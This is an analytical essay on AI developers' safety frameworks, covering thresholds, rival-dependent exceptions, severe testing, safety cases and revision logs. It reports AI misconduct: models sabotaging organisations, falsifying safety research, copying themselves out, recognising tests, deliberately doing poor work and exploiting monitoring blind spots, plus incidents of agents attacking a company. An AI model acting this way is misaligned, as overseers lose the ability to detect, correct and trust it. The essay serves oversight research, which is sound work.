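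Anthropic's ordinary weapons threshold no longer triggers anything new, because the safeguards it calls for are already in place. Its threshold for novel weapons is far more exact. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars, there might be hundreds of such specialists, the comparison is with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon would be at least as harmful as COVID-19. These details would make it much easier for outsiders to agree on what the threshold means, though they might still disagree about whether a given model crosses it.

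Anthropic's duty at this threshold is modest. It will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying ways to make such weapons, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. It includes the much stronger security that would stop a well-resourced thief only as a recommendation for the whole industry. OpenAI's comparable threshold, Critical, is defined less precisely but calls for a halt.

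Anthropic says its policy is flexible because it can't yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a "strong argument" for safety, but concedes that developers will disagree about what makes an argument strong. It would prefer that third parties judge the arguments. For now, its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of its models' risks, only in narrow circumstances. For example, it requires review if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that works alongside Anthropic's board, asks for one.

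Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that it has some warning before a model gets there. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the company finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, it may move the threshold. This is reasonable, since an alert that harmless models keep setting off is useless. But the framework doesn't specify who makes these judgements, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had moved a threshold to make it more accurate or to avoid setting off the alert. For a model that reaches the critical level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the "appropriate governance function" must accept it.

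METR's list shows that Meta's framework contains the right kinds of clauses, but not how strong they are. The same list records Anthropic as having conditions for halting development, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause two months later.

xAI mentions risk tiers and thresholds without setting out any. Its framework requires the risks to be "acceptable", apparently in xAI's own opinion. It needs no exception clause, because it rules out so little.

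### xAI's numerical limit

An earlier xAI framework, from 2025, did include a numerical threshold. According to the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's misalignment criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark. It planned to add limits on other benchmarks later.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) introduces a test meant to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The test puts a model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. According to Scale AI, some prompts directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't hold, while others apply the pressure more subtly.

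This test does better on the first two of the five questions than almost anything in the current frameworks. Two outsiders who ran the benchmark in the same way would get roughly the same rate and agree on whether it was below one half. But the post's objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment seems right. A model might answer every MASK prompt honestly and still insert a hidden flaw into its developer's code when nobody had asked it about the code. Another might play a lying press officer in a chat and be no danger to anyone. The limit was also very lenient, since a model could lie in almost half the cases and pass.

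xAI's own model soon broke the limit. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts, the company announced within a week of publishing the framework that it had released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that people would mostly use it for programming rather than as a general assistant, so the result was no serious concern.

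If MASK results don't matter for a programming model, xAI chose the wrong test for it. But the limit, as the post quotes it, made no exception for programming models, and xAI did not openly acknowledge exceeding it. Outsiders could see that it had by comparing the model's result with the limit. The current framework still refers to benchmarks but sets no limit on any of them, so readers can no longer make that comparison. xAI could have kept a numerical limit and changed what it measured, for example by limiting how often a model sabotages a programming task in a controlled environment.

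### Exceptions that depend on rivals

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes OpenAI's April 2025 announcement that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The announcement set four conditions, the first being that OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. OpenAI would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

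The promise of a public acknowledgement is the easiest of these to check. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard under this clause without acknowledging it publicly, an employee or an outside tester could show that it had broken its promise.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps novices make a pathogen and refuses nothing. Since anyone could get this help from the rival, OpenAI could remove half of its filters and truthfully say that the overall risk had hardly changed, as long as its model was no better than the rival's and no easier to obtain. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. It would also matter a great deal whether OpenAI restored its filters if the rival later added some.

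Google DeepMind can reach a similar result without invoking a special clause. When it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. The framework's rationale is that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if others are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google DeepMind may also accept a level of security against theft because other developers apply the same level to similar models. The framework doesn't require the company to announce that it has relied on either comparison, so outsiders may never know when it has.

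The framework doesn't use the comparison everywhere, though. For models that can speed up or automate AI research, the listed considerations for deployment include how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave, but not what other companies have released. The comparison of security levels still applies to these models.

### The three scenarios in Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios could oblige Anthropic to delay its work. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

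The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed to get one.

To know that this scenario applies, Anthropic would have to know what its competitors are training and what they have not released. Public benchmark scores wouldn't be enough, since a rival may keep its best model for internal use. The evidence also has to be clear, which is hard to achieve when rivals keep their plans secret. Yet the obligation to delay ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic therefore needs strong evidence to start a delay but can end one by changing its mind, which a company worried about losing its lead would find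 easy to do.

The case "Competitors have strong safety measures" is in some ways the opposite. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, as far as it can judge them, and will delay until it can do so.

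To check this condition, Anthropic would have to identify every company close to such a model and assess each one's safety arguments. Some of the best evidence, such as the results of break-in tests or the monitoring of models used internally, would be confidential. Because the condition covers all of these companies, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the obligation.

The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to match it. This scenario is the easiest of the three to establish, since Anthropic needs to know about only one safeguard at one company, and a competitor that wants others to copy its safeguard has good reason to publish the details. The scenario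 also applies to Anthropic's current models. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything in this scenario, and it can avoid the duty by concluding that the safeguard would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor.

The appendix doesn't cover the situation that people who worry about an AI race fear most, where Anthropic and a careless rival are both close to a highly capable model. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first scenario doesn't apply, and the rival lacks strong safety measures, so the second doesn't either. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it has clarified in its log of policy updates that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Every company has that freedom, though, so an outsider could never show that Anthropic had failed to use it properly.

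The appendix may bind Anthropic only a little. Anthropic says it expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It deserves credit for saying so, but these two conditional delays are much weaker than a promise that depends only on Anthropic's own models.

### Approval for marginal-risk arguments

Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already impose. Anthropic's policy lets the company go ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is low, even if it thinks AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry. In that case, it must also explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage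 regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

This is a real check because people who don't run the company day to day can refuse. It also requires Anthropic to write down reasoning that companies could otherwise keep private. Google DeepMind's framework allows much the same argument without requiring higher approval.

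The weak point is the phrase "major role". The policy gives no measure of it and leaves interpretation of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer could therefore decide that the argument had played only a minor role, and then only the officer and the chief executive would need to approve. The board and the Trust would still receive the report and could object, but only after the decision. A stricter rule could require the board and the Trust to approve whenever Anthropic would not have gone ahead if it were the only developer.

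### Whether such exceptions are justified

The best argument for these clauses is that one company pausing alone might not make anyone safer. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

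Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each impose an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 percent, so most of the danger remains.

Now suppose that the company's research and example, if it stays, reduce each of the nine rivals' risk from 1 to 0.8 percent. With the company still in the race, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.992⁹, or about 7.9 percent, which is lower than if it had stopped. If its presence instead pushes its rivals to hurry, and their risk rises to 1.2 percent each, the total is about 11.2 percent, and the company should have stopped. The case for the exception therefore rests on a belief about how a company affects its rivals, and none of the clauses asks the company to measure that effect. (Anthropic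 does have to discuss the benefits of continuing.)

Relying on marginal risk also creates a problem. Each of the ten companies can truthfully say that it adds only about one percentage point to a danger that comes mostly from the others. If all ten act on this, together they impose a risk of nearly 10 percent, even though each is right about its own contribution. Anthropic's definition refers to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems, but those risks are unavoidable only if the other companies can't agree to stop as well.

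Another argument in favour is about honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund consider what Anthropic could have done with a promise it no longer expected to keep. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used an existing escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option they prefer. They also report a concern that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

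That concern has some merit, and it applies to any strict if-then commitment where the company that would bear the burden of acting also decides whether the threshold has been met. But letting someone else decide would also address the concern, without weakening what the company must do once the threshold is met.

The main objection to the clauses is that nobody may ever be able to show that the condition holds. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' unreleased models, and its rivals have commercial reasons not to let it. If a delay depends on facts that no one can establish, the company may never have to delay, even if it honestly intends to keep its promise. Williams and Freund point out that the default matters here, because Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't keep up. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones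 only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about rivals therefore now keeps the strong safeguards from being adopted, when it used to leave them in place.

Conditional promises can also prevent one another from taking effect. If every company waits for strong evidence that all the others are careful, no company has to be careful first, and the evidence never appears. Exceptions that allow weaker safeguards can have a worse effect. Suppose a rival releases a dangerous model with no filter, and OpenAI relaxes its own filter without removing it. Google DeepMind could then count OpenAI's weaker filter as a reason that its own release would add little risk. Each company could stay more careful than the one it compared itself with while the general standard fell.

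Williams and Freund add that a company that pauses makes a sacrifice, which shows that it takes the danger seriously and might move governments or other companies to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would get the same reaction if it called the danger unacceptably high but the company went ahead anyway. They were still less worried than other critics about losing the commitment to pause, partly because they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause.

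A common standard could remove much of the difficulty by giving each company better evidence about the others. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI proposed at the end of November that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability, so that cautious companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. For the first level, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. If an independent body checked these demonstrations, Anthropic could find out whether its competitors had strong safety measures without inspecting them itself.

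## Asking whether a safety test could have failed

A safety test can have a precise threshold, an independent judge and no exceptions, and still be worthless if a dangerous model would also pass it. Suppose the hypothetical developer's outside testers spend two hundred hours trying to get past its filter and fail. That is evidence the filter works if the testers were skilled, but if they kept typing the same ten requests, they would have failed against almost any filter, so the developer has learned little.

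### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, says that for data to support a claim, they must agree with it, and the claim must have been very unlikely to pass so well if it were false. Mayo (2019), in a talk also titled *Severe Testing*, gives a minimum requirement: a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. A sincere effort to find flaws is not enough, because testers who lack time, skill or access may still have little chance of finding them.

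An example with invented numbers shows how much a test's severity matters. Of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, so any one model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe before the test. Of the 900 safe models, 95 percent pass, or 855. How much a pass changes that 10 percent chance then depends on how often the unsafe models pass.

| How often unsafe models pass | Unsafe models among all that pass | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
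|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 of 860 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 60 of 915 | 6.6% |
| 95% | 95 of 950 | 10% |

Passing the strict test in the first row removes most of the worry, while passing the lenient test in the second row removes only about a third of it, though the developer could announce either result in the same words. Unsafe models pass the test in the last row as often as safe ones, so passing it is no evidence of safety.

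Failing the lenient test doesn't settle much either. Forty unsafe models and 45 safe ones fail it, so a developer whose model failed could truthfully say the model was more likely safe than not.

Mayo would object to part of this illustration, because for her severity measures how well someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. This matters in practice because the final probability depends on the starting one, which a developer can choose. If a confident developer starts from a 1 percent chance that its model is unsafe, a pass on the lenient test lowers the chance to 0.6 percent. A more worried developer who starts from 10 percent reaches the same figure with a pass on the strict test. A reader should therefore ask how often the test catches unsafe models before asking how confident the developer is.

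A developer can also weaken a strict test by repeating it and reporting only the best result. An unsafe model with a 5 percent chance of passing each run has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This is why Mayo treats how researchers selected their results as part of the evidence. A developer that publishes a pass should also publish how many times it ran the test and what it changed between runs.

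A test may also be severe for a narrower claim than the one the developer makes. Mayo discusses the example of a single white swan, which refutes the claim that all swans are black but hardly supports the claim that 90 percent of swans are white, since many other percentages fit equally well. Similarly, a test might show that a model refuses direct requests for weapons advice without showing that it refuses disguised ones.

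### Ambiguous evidence in biology

Answering the questions in developers' quick biology tests is easier than making a weapon, so the tests are severe in only one direction. A low score is good evidence that a model is harmless, but a high score doesn't settle whether it is dangerous.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic doesn't think they support a strong argument that the risk is high, either. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". To learn more, someone has to watch novices work in a laboratory.

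*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale than any earlier public study. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and the models ran without their safety classifiers.

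The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, such as growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but none of the differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped.

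Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

This doesn't refute people who think the models gave novices dangerous help. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which makes it about as lenient as the test in the second row of the table. By a standard approximation, it would have needed more than 400 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance. The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

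The trial is also consistent with the view that the models gave little dangerous help. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. The estimate of 1.4 fits a modest benefit, and its interval includes no benefit. Even an exact estimate might not have ended the argument, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for how much help is too much.

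The trial did count heavily against one belief, because people had recorded it as a numerical prediction. In a companion study, biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

When the trial's results appeared in February 2026, the models it had tested were already old. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Anthropic describes this as a general problem, since more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. A developer that cites the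 trial to defend a newer model relies on the auxiliary assumption that the newer model helps novices no more than the old ones did. The trial could not test that assumption.

### From preset tests to a case for safety

Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations that the company specified in advance. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, moved towards an affirmative case for safety, in which the company argues from all the available evidence that a model is still far enough from a capability threshold.

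Requiring a company to argue that its model is safe has advantages over relying on preset tests. Preset tests go out of date, as the quick biology tests did, and some measure the wrong thing from the start, as xAI's limit on dishonesty did. And if a company treats a model as safe until it fails a test on a list, it will miss any danger that nobody thought to list. A company that has to argue for safety can't simply point to the absence of a failed test.

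The change also made Anthropic's claims harder to refute. Suppose a developer says that a score above 50 percent on a biology test would mean its model has crossed the threshold, and the model scores 80. Under the old approach, the model has crossed it. Under the new one, the developer can reply that the questions were too easy, cite the laboratory trial in which only four of 77 people succeeded, and conclude that the model is still below the threshold. That conclusion may well be right. But if the model had scored 40, the developer could have cited the same test as evidence of safety, so the test could only have helped its case.

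A company can keep most of the advantages of an affirmative case without this problem if, before testing a model, it writes down which results would make it withdraw its argument. It can still consider any other evidence that turns up.

The "strong argument" that Anthropic asks for in its current policy continues this approach, though Anthropic hopes to make its recommendations more specific. For the risk that AI systems will sabotage the organisations using them, Anthropic accepts that the argument may at first be simple and rest mostly on what the models can't yet do. As the models improve, it expects developers to also need evidence from monitoring and from studies of whether the models tend to deceive people.

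### Confirmation bias and defeaters

A developer that writes out such an argument with its evidence has produced a safety case. Engineers have used safety cases for decades in industries such as oil, rail and aviation, and some of them distrust the method. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, warns that it invites confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will usually find some. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

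The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the main dangers, partly because nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after thirty years of successful flying. Those thirty years were some evidence of safety but not a severe test of this danger, since an aircraft with a flaw that rarely causes a fire could easily fly that long without one.

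One remedy is to list defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might fail. For the hypothetical developer's filter, a defeater might contradict the claim directly, as when a customer gets weapons advice. It might cast doubt on the evidence, for example if the testers attacked a stricter filter than customers get. Or it might show that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim. If all the testers wrote in English, their failure to get past the filter is weak evidence that it blocks requests in other languages. For each defeater, the developer should describe how it looked for the problem, what it found and what it has not yet checked.

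The people who wrote the argument are unlikely to think of every defeater, so outsiders need to contribute. In an early example, Anthropic (2025) asked its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR to comment on the full text of its pilot risk report, which assessed the danger of sabotage by its models as of summer 2025. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, someone who worked on the report calls it the first document from a frontier company that one could reasonably describe as a safety case for this kind of danger.

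METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disputed part of the argument. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. On this view, the evaluations were not a severe test for such reasoning. METR still considered extensive reasoning of this kind unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Those reasons weaken as models become more capable.

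### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a much longer safety case. The report covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Besides chemical and biological weapons and automated research, it addresses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic is concerned that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems could use that access to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

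The company classifies the misalignment it might face by whether it already knows about it and whether it affects a model's behaviour everywhere or only in certain situations. For each kind, it considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. It supports these estimates with eight numbered claims, so a critic can attack one and see which of the others depend on it.

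Most of them depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because it has not seen any in similar earlier models. This is good evidence only if Anthropic would probably have noticed such misalignment. If the first claim is false, a badly misaligned model could produce the same clean record as a safe one, as in the last row of the table.

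Models may be able to recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. In its policy, Anthropic says it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In the August report, it argues that it has tested its assessment process against this problem. It also cites experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, and the bad behaviour was easy to see. These experiments test whether the company can catch obvious misalignment, but a model that had learned to hide its aims might look quite different.

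Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, points out that misaligned goals may survive training only in a model that can conceal them, since training would otherwise tend to remove them. If so, covert capabilities could be rare among models in general but common among misaligned ones. As the table shows, the value of a pass depends on how often unsafe models pass, and good results from ordinary models don't reveal that. Redwood also notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not missed any dangerous tendencies.

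Anthropic's claim about catching harmful behaviour inside the company is easier to test. Anthropic argues that a model trying to do harm would probably try more than once, that many attempts would happen where the company monitors its systems, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. Suppose monitoring catches 30 percent of attempts. If the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if the model has found a blind spot and uses it every time, ten attempts give the monitoring no better chance of catching it than one. Anthropic could test for such blind spots by having people or models make harmful attempts, letting them learn from the ones that succeed, and publishing how many the monitoring caught.

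It also matters how much of the system such a test covers. Anthropic first published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Mythos Preview, on April 7. Three days later, the company clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The evidence for the whole system was therefore weaker than readers of the original version might have thought.

The August report does contain defeaters, many of which a company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out. Anthropic admits that a model that deliberately does poor work would be hard to detect, and that the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving its model Mythos 5. It is less sure than before that misalignment would be obvious, because OpenAI's agents had since attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely"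 to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned everywhere in a way nobody has discovered.

Admitting a weakness is still different from naming a result that would change the conclusion. Anthropic could have said beforehand that it would withdraw a particular claim if the unread transcripts showed the model knowingly hiding its actions from the people supervising it. Without such a commitment, it can decide what the transcripts mean after reading them. The claim that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient has a similar problem. Anthropic thought carefully about what might go wrong, but as Mayo points out, sincere effort is not enough. A better test would be to have outsiders draw up their own list without seeing Anthropic's, and count the serious dangers Anthropic had missed.

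Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the new rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1, explaining that the incidents had made it more uncertain. The change is evidence that Anthropic doesn't hold its belief about this risk as pure doctrine. A more sceptical reader could say that one small step on a verbal scale was the least it could do. Anthropic could answer by stating which further incidents would make it raise the rating again.

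In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to doubt that such reports would be worth much. Some of the contents of Anthropic's report alarmed him, but on balance it made him moderately more optimistic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. He says his conclusion depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst. Readers of a safety case can't check that auxiliary assumption themselves, but a reviewer with access to the full record could.

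## Judging revisions: correction in light of evidence, or protection from it

A developer that learns its test was badly designed ought to rewrite it. A developer that is about to fail a good test has reason to rewrite it too, and will probably call the change a lesson learned. To tell these cases apart, a reader can compare the old and new versions of a framework and record six things about each change:

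1. Direction: did the commitment become stricter, looser or neither?
2. Reason: why does the developer say it made the change?
3. Evidence: had anyone observed something that supports this reason before the change, or is the reason only a prediction or an argument?
4. Distance: how close was a model to the old line?
5. Disclosure: did the developer announce the change and explain it?
6. Testability: could an outsider show that the developer had broken the new commitment?

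Suppose the hypothetical developer cuts its filter testing from two hundred hours to one hundred. It is probably correcting a wasteful rule if it publishes records of twenty earlier rounds in which every successful attack came within the first forty hours. But if it makes the cut when its testers are at hour 90 and making progress, and its only explanation is that two hundred hours was excessive, it is probably protecting a launch date.

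A developer learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, so honest corrections will often come at suspicious moments. It helps to ask whether the stated reason for a revision would have been just as good a year earlier. If so, the developer should be able to explain why it acted only when the commitment was about to constrain it.

Whether the revised commitment can still be tested deserves the most weight in judging a revision, because a company that loosens a rule in good faith has little reason to make its next failure harder to see.

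### Anthropic's changes since 2023

Anthropic is the easiest company to judge in this way because it publishes a log of changes to its safety policy, usually with reasons. The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes back to the first policy.

| Change | Direction | Reason given | Evidence beforehand | Distance from the old line | Disclosure | Testable afterwards? |
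|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | The ability doesn't call for ASL-3 safeguards | None cited | All models still at ASL-2 | Log | Partly |
| October 2024: evaluations every six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent rounds crowded out better tests | A year's experience | One round had finished three days late | Log | Yes |
| March 2025: no promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Looser | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | None cited | ASL-3 less than two months away | Log | Hardly |
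| 14 May 2025: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Theft by a few employees adds little risk | None cited | ASL-3 eight days away | Log | With inside access |
| February 2026: unilateral pause promise removed | Looser | A lone pause could leave careless rivals in front | Mixed | Next level possibly within two years | Announcement; log only refers to it | Hardly |
| April 2026: Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over outside reviews | Stricter | None | None cited | No line loosened | Log | Yes |

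The longer evaluation interval is the clearest example of correction, because Anthropic had tried the three-month schedule for a year and the new interval is as easy to check as the old one.

The replication threshold is harder to judge. In 2023 Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could survive and spread without human help. A year later it made this ability a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought the ability called for ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. Replacing a provisional threshold is sensible, and Anthropic added one for AI that speeds up AI research at the same time. But it cited no experiment or incident that had changed its mind, so readers can't tell what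 evidence would have led it to keep the old threshold.

Anthropic had promised that by the time it built a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would have worked out how to recognise one that needed ASL-4. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that thresholds don't naturally come in levels and that grouping them added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, a commitment that would be hard to break.

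In Anthropic's favour, it also defined a new threshold that month, for models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. Readers could therefore see what the next threshold was, but not which safeguards it would require, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. Williams and Freund note that the company never clearly defined them.

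Version 2.2's only change was to widen an exception in the ASL-3 security standard, which requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from most thieves, including its own employees. The exception had covered only highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 extended it to anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, whether or not they were working for a state.

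Anthropic argued that a biological weapons catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the filters on almost any request) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a respectable argument, but one employee who stole the weights and put them online could give everyone an unguarded model. There is no sign in the log that Anthropic had learned anything new about insiders that spring. Perhaps staff checking compliance noticed that the standard covered people it was never intended to cover, but Anthropic could have said so. Without such an explanation, this change looks more like protection from evidence than either of the October 2024 changes does.

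The first five changes in the table all loosen a commitment. If honest corrections were equally likely to loosen or tighten commitments, five in a row would loosen them about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But Anthropic may have set its first rules cautiously, in which case honest corrections would tend to loosen them. The table also leaves out the thresholds that Anthropic added in October 2024 and March 2025. A meaningful count would require classifying every change, because a selection of the most interesting ones can produce almost any result.

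Since February 2026 Anthropic has amended the policy four times, making it stricter in some ways and possibly looser in others. In April it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and promised the Trust regular briefings. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the weapon to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Comparable damage is now enough, which makes the threshold stricter. But the model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, when before it only had to give a capable team significant help, and this change may make the threshold looser.

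In July Anthropic dropped its requirement that all employees with regular clearance receive fully unredacted Risk Reports, and required instead that at least 200 employees receive them. It said some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. It also promised to disclose when it had redacted the public version, as it had already done in its previous report.

A change log can also be incomplete. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could relax its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic widened this exception in the second version, under which it might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's log lists eleven notable changes for October 2024, but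 not this one.

The February 2026 revision was the largest, but its log entry is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement. Williams and Freund found that in that revision Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy, without explaining why in the new text. Readers who want to catch such changes have to compare the old and new policies.

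### The 2025 revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The same questions apply to other developers' revisions.

| Change | Direction | Reason given | Evidence beforehand | Distance from the old line | Disclosure | Testable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: requirements may change after a rival's high-risk release | Looser | The release may have changed the overall risk | None; it concerns a future event | Close to High in biology | Announcement | Partly |
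| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Looser | Other company rules cover it | None cited | Some models at medium, the highest level it could release | Announcement | No threshold left |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: a recommended level of security for each threshold | Stricter | Different abilities need different protection | None needed | No line loosened | Announcement | With inside access |
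| Google DeepMind, September 2025: new threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | Models could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | Its own research on manipulation | No line loosened | Announcement | Partly |

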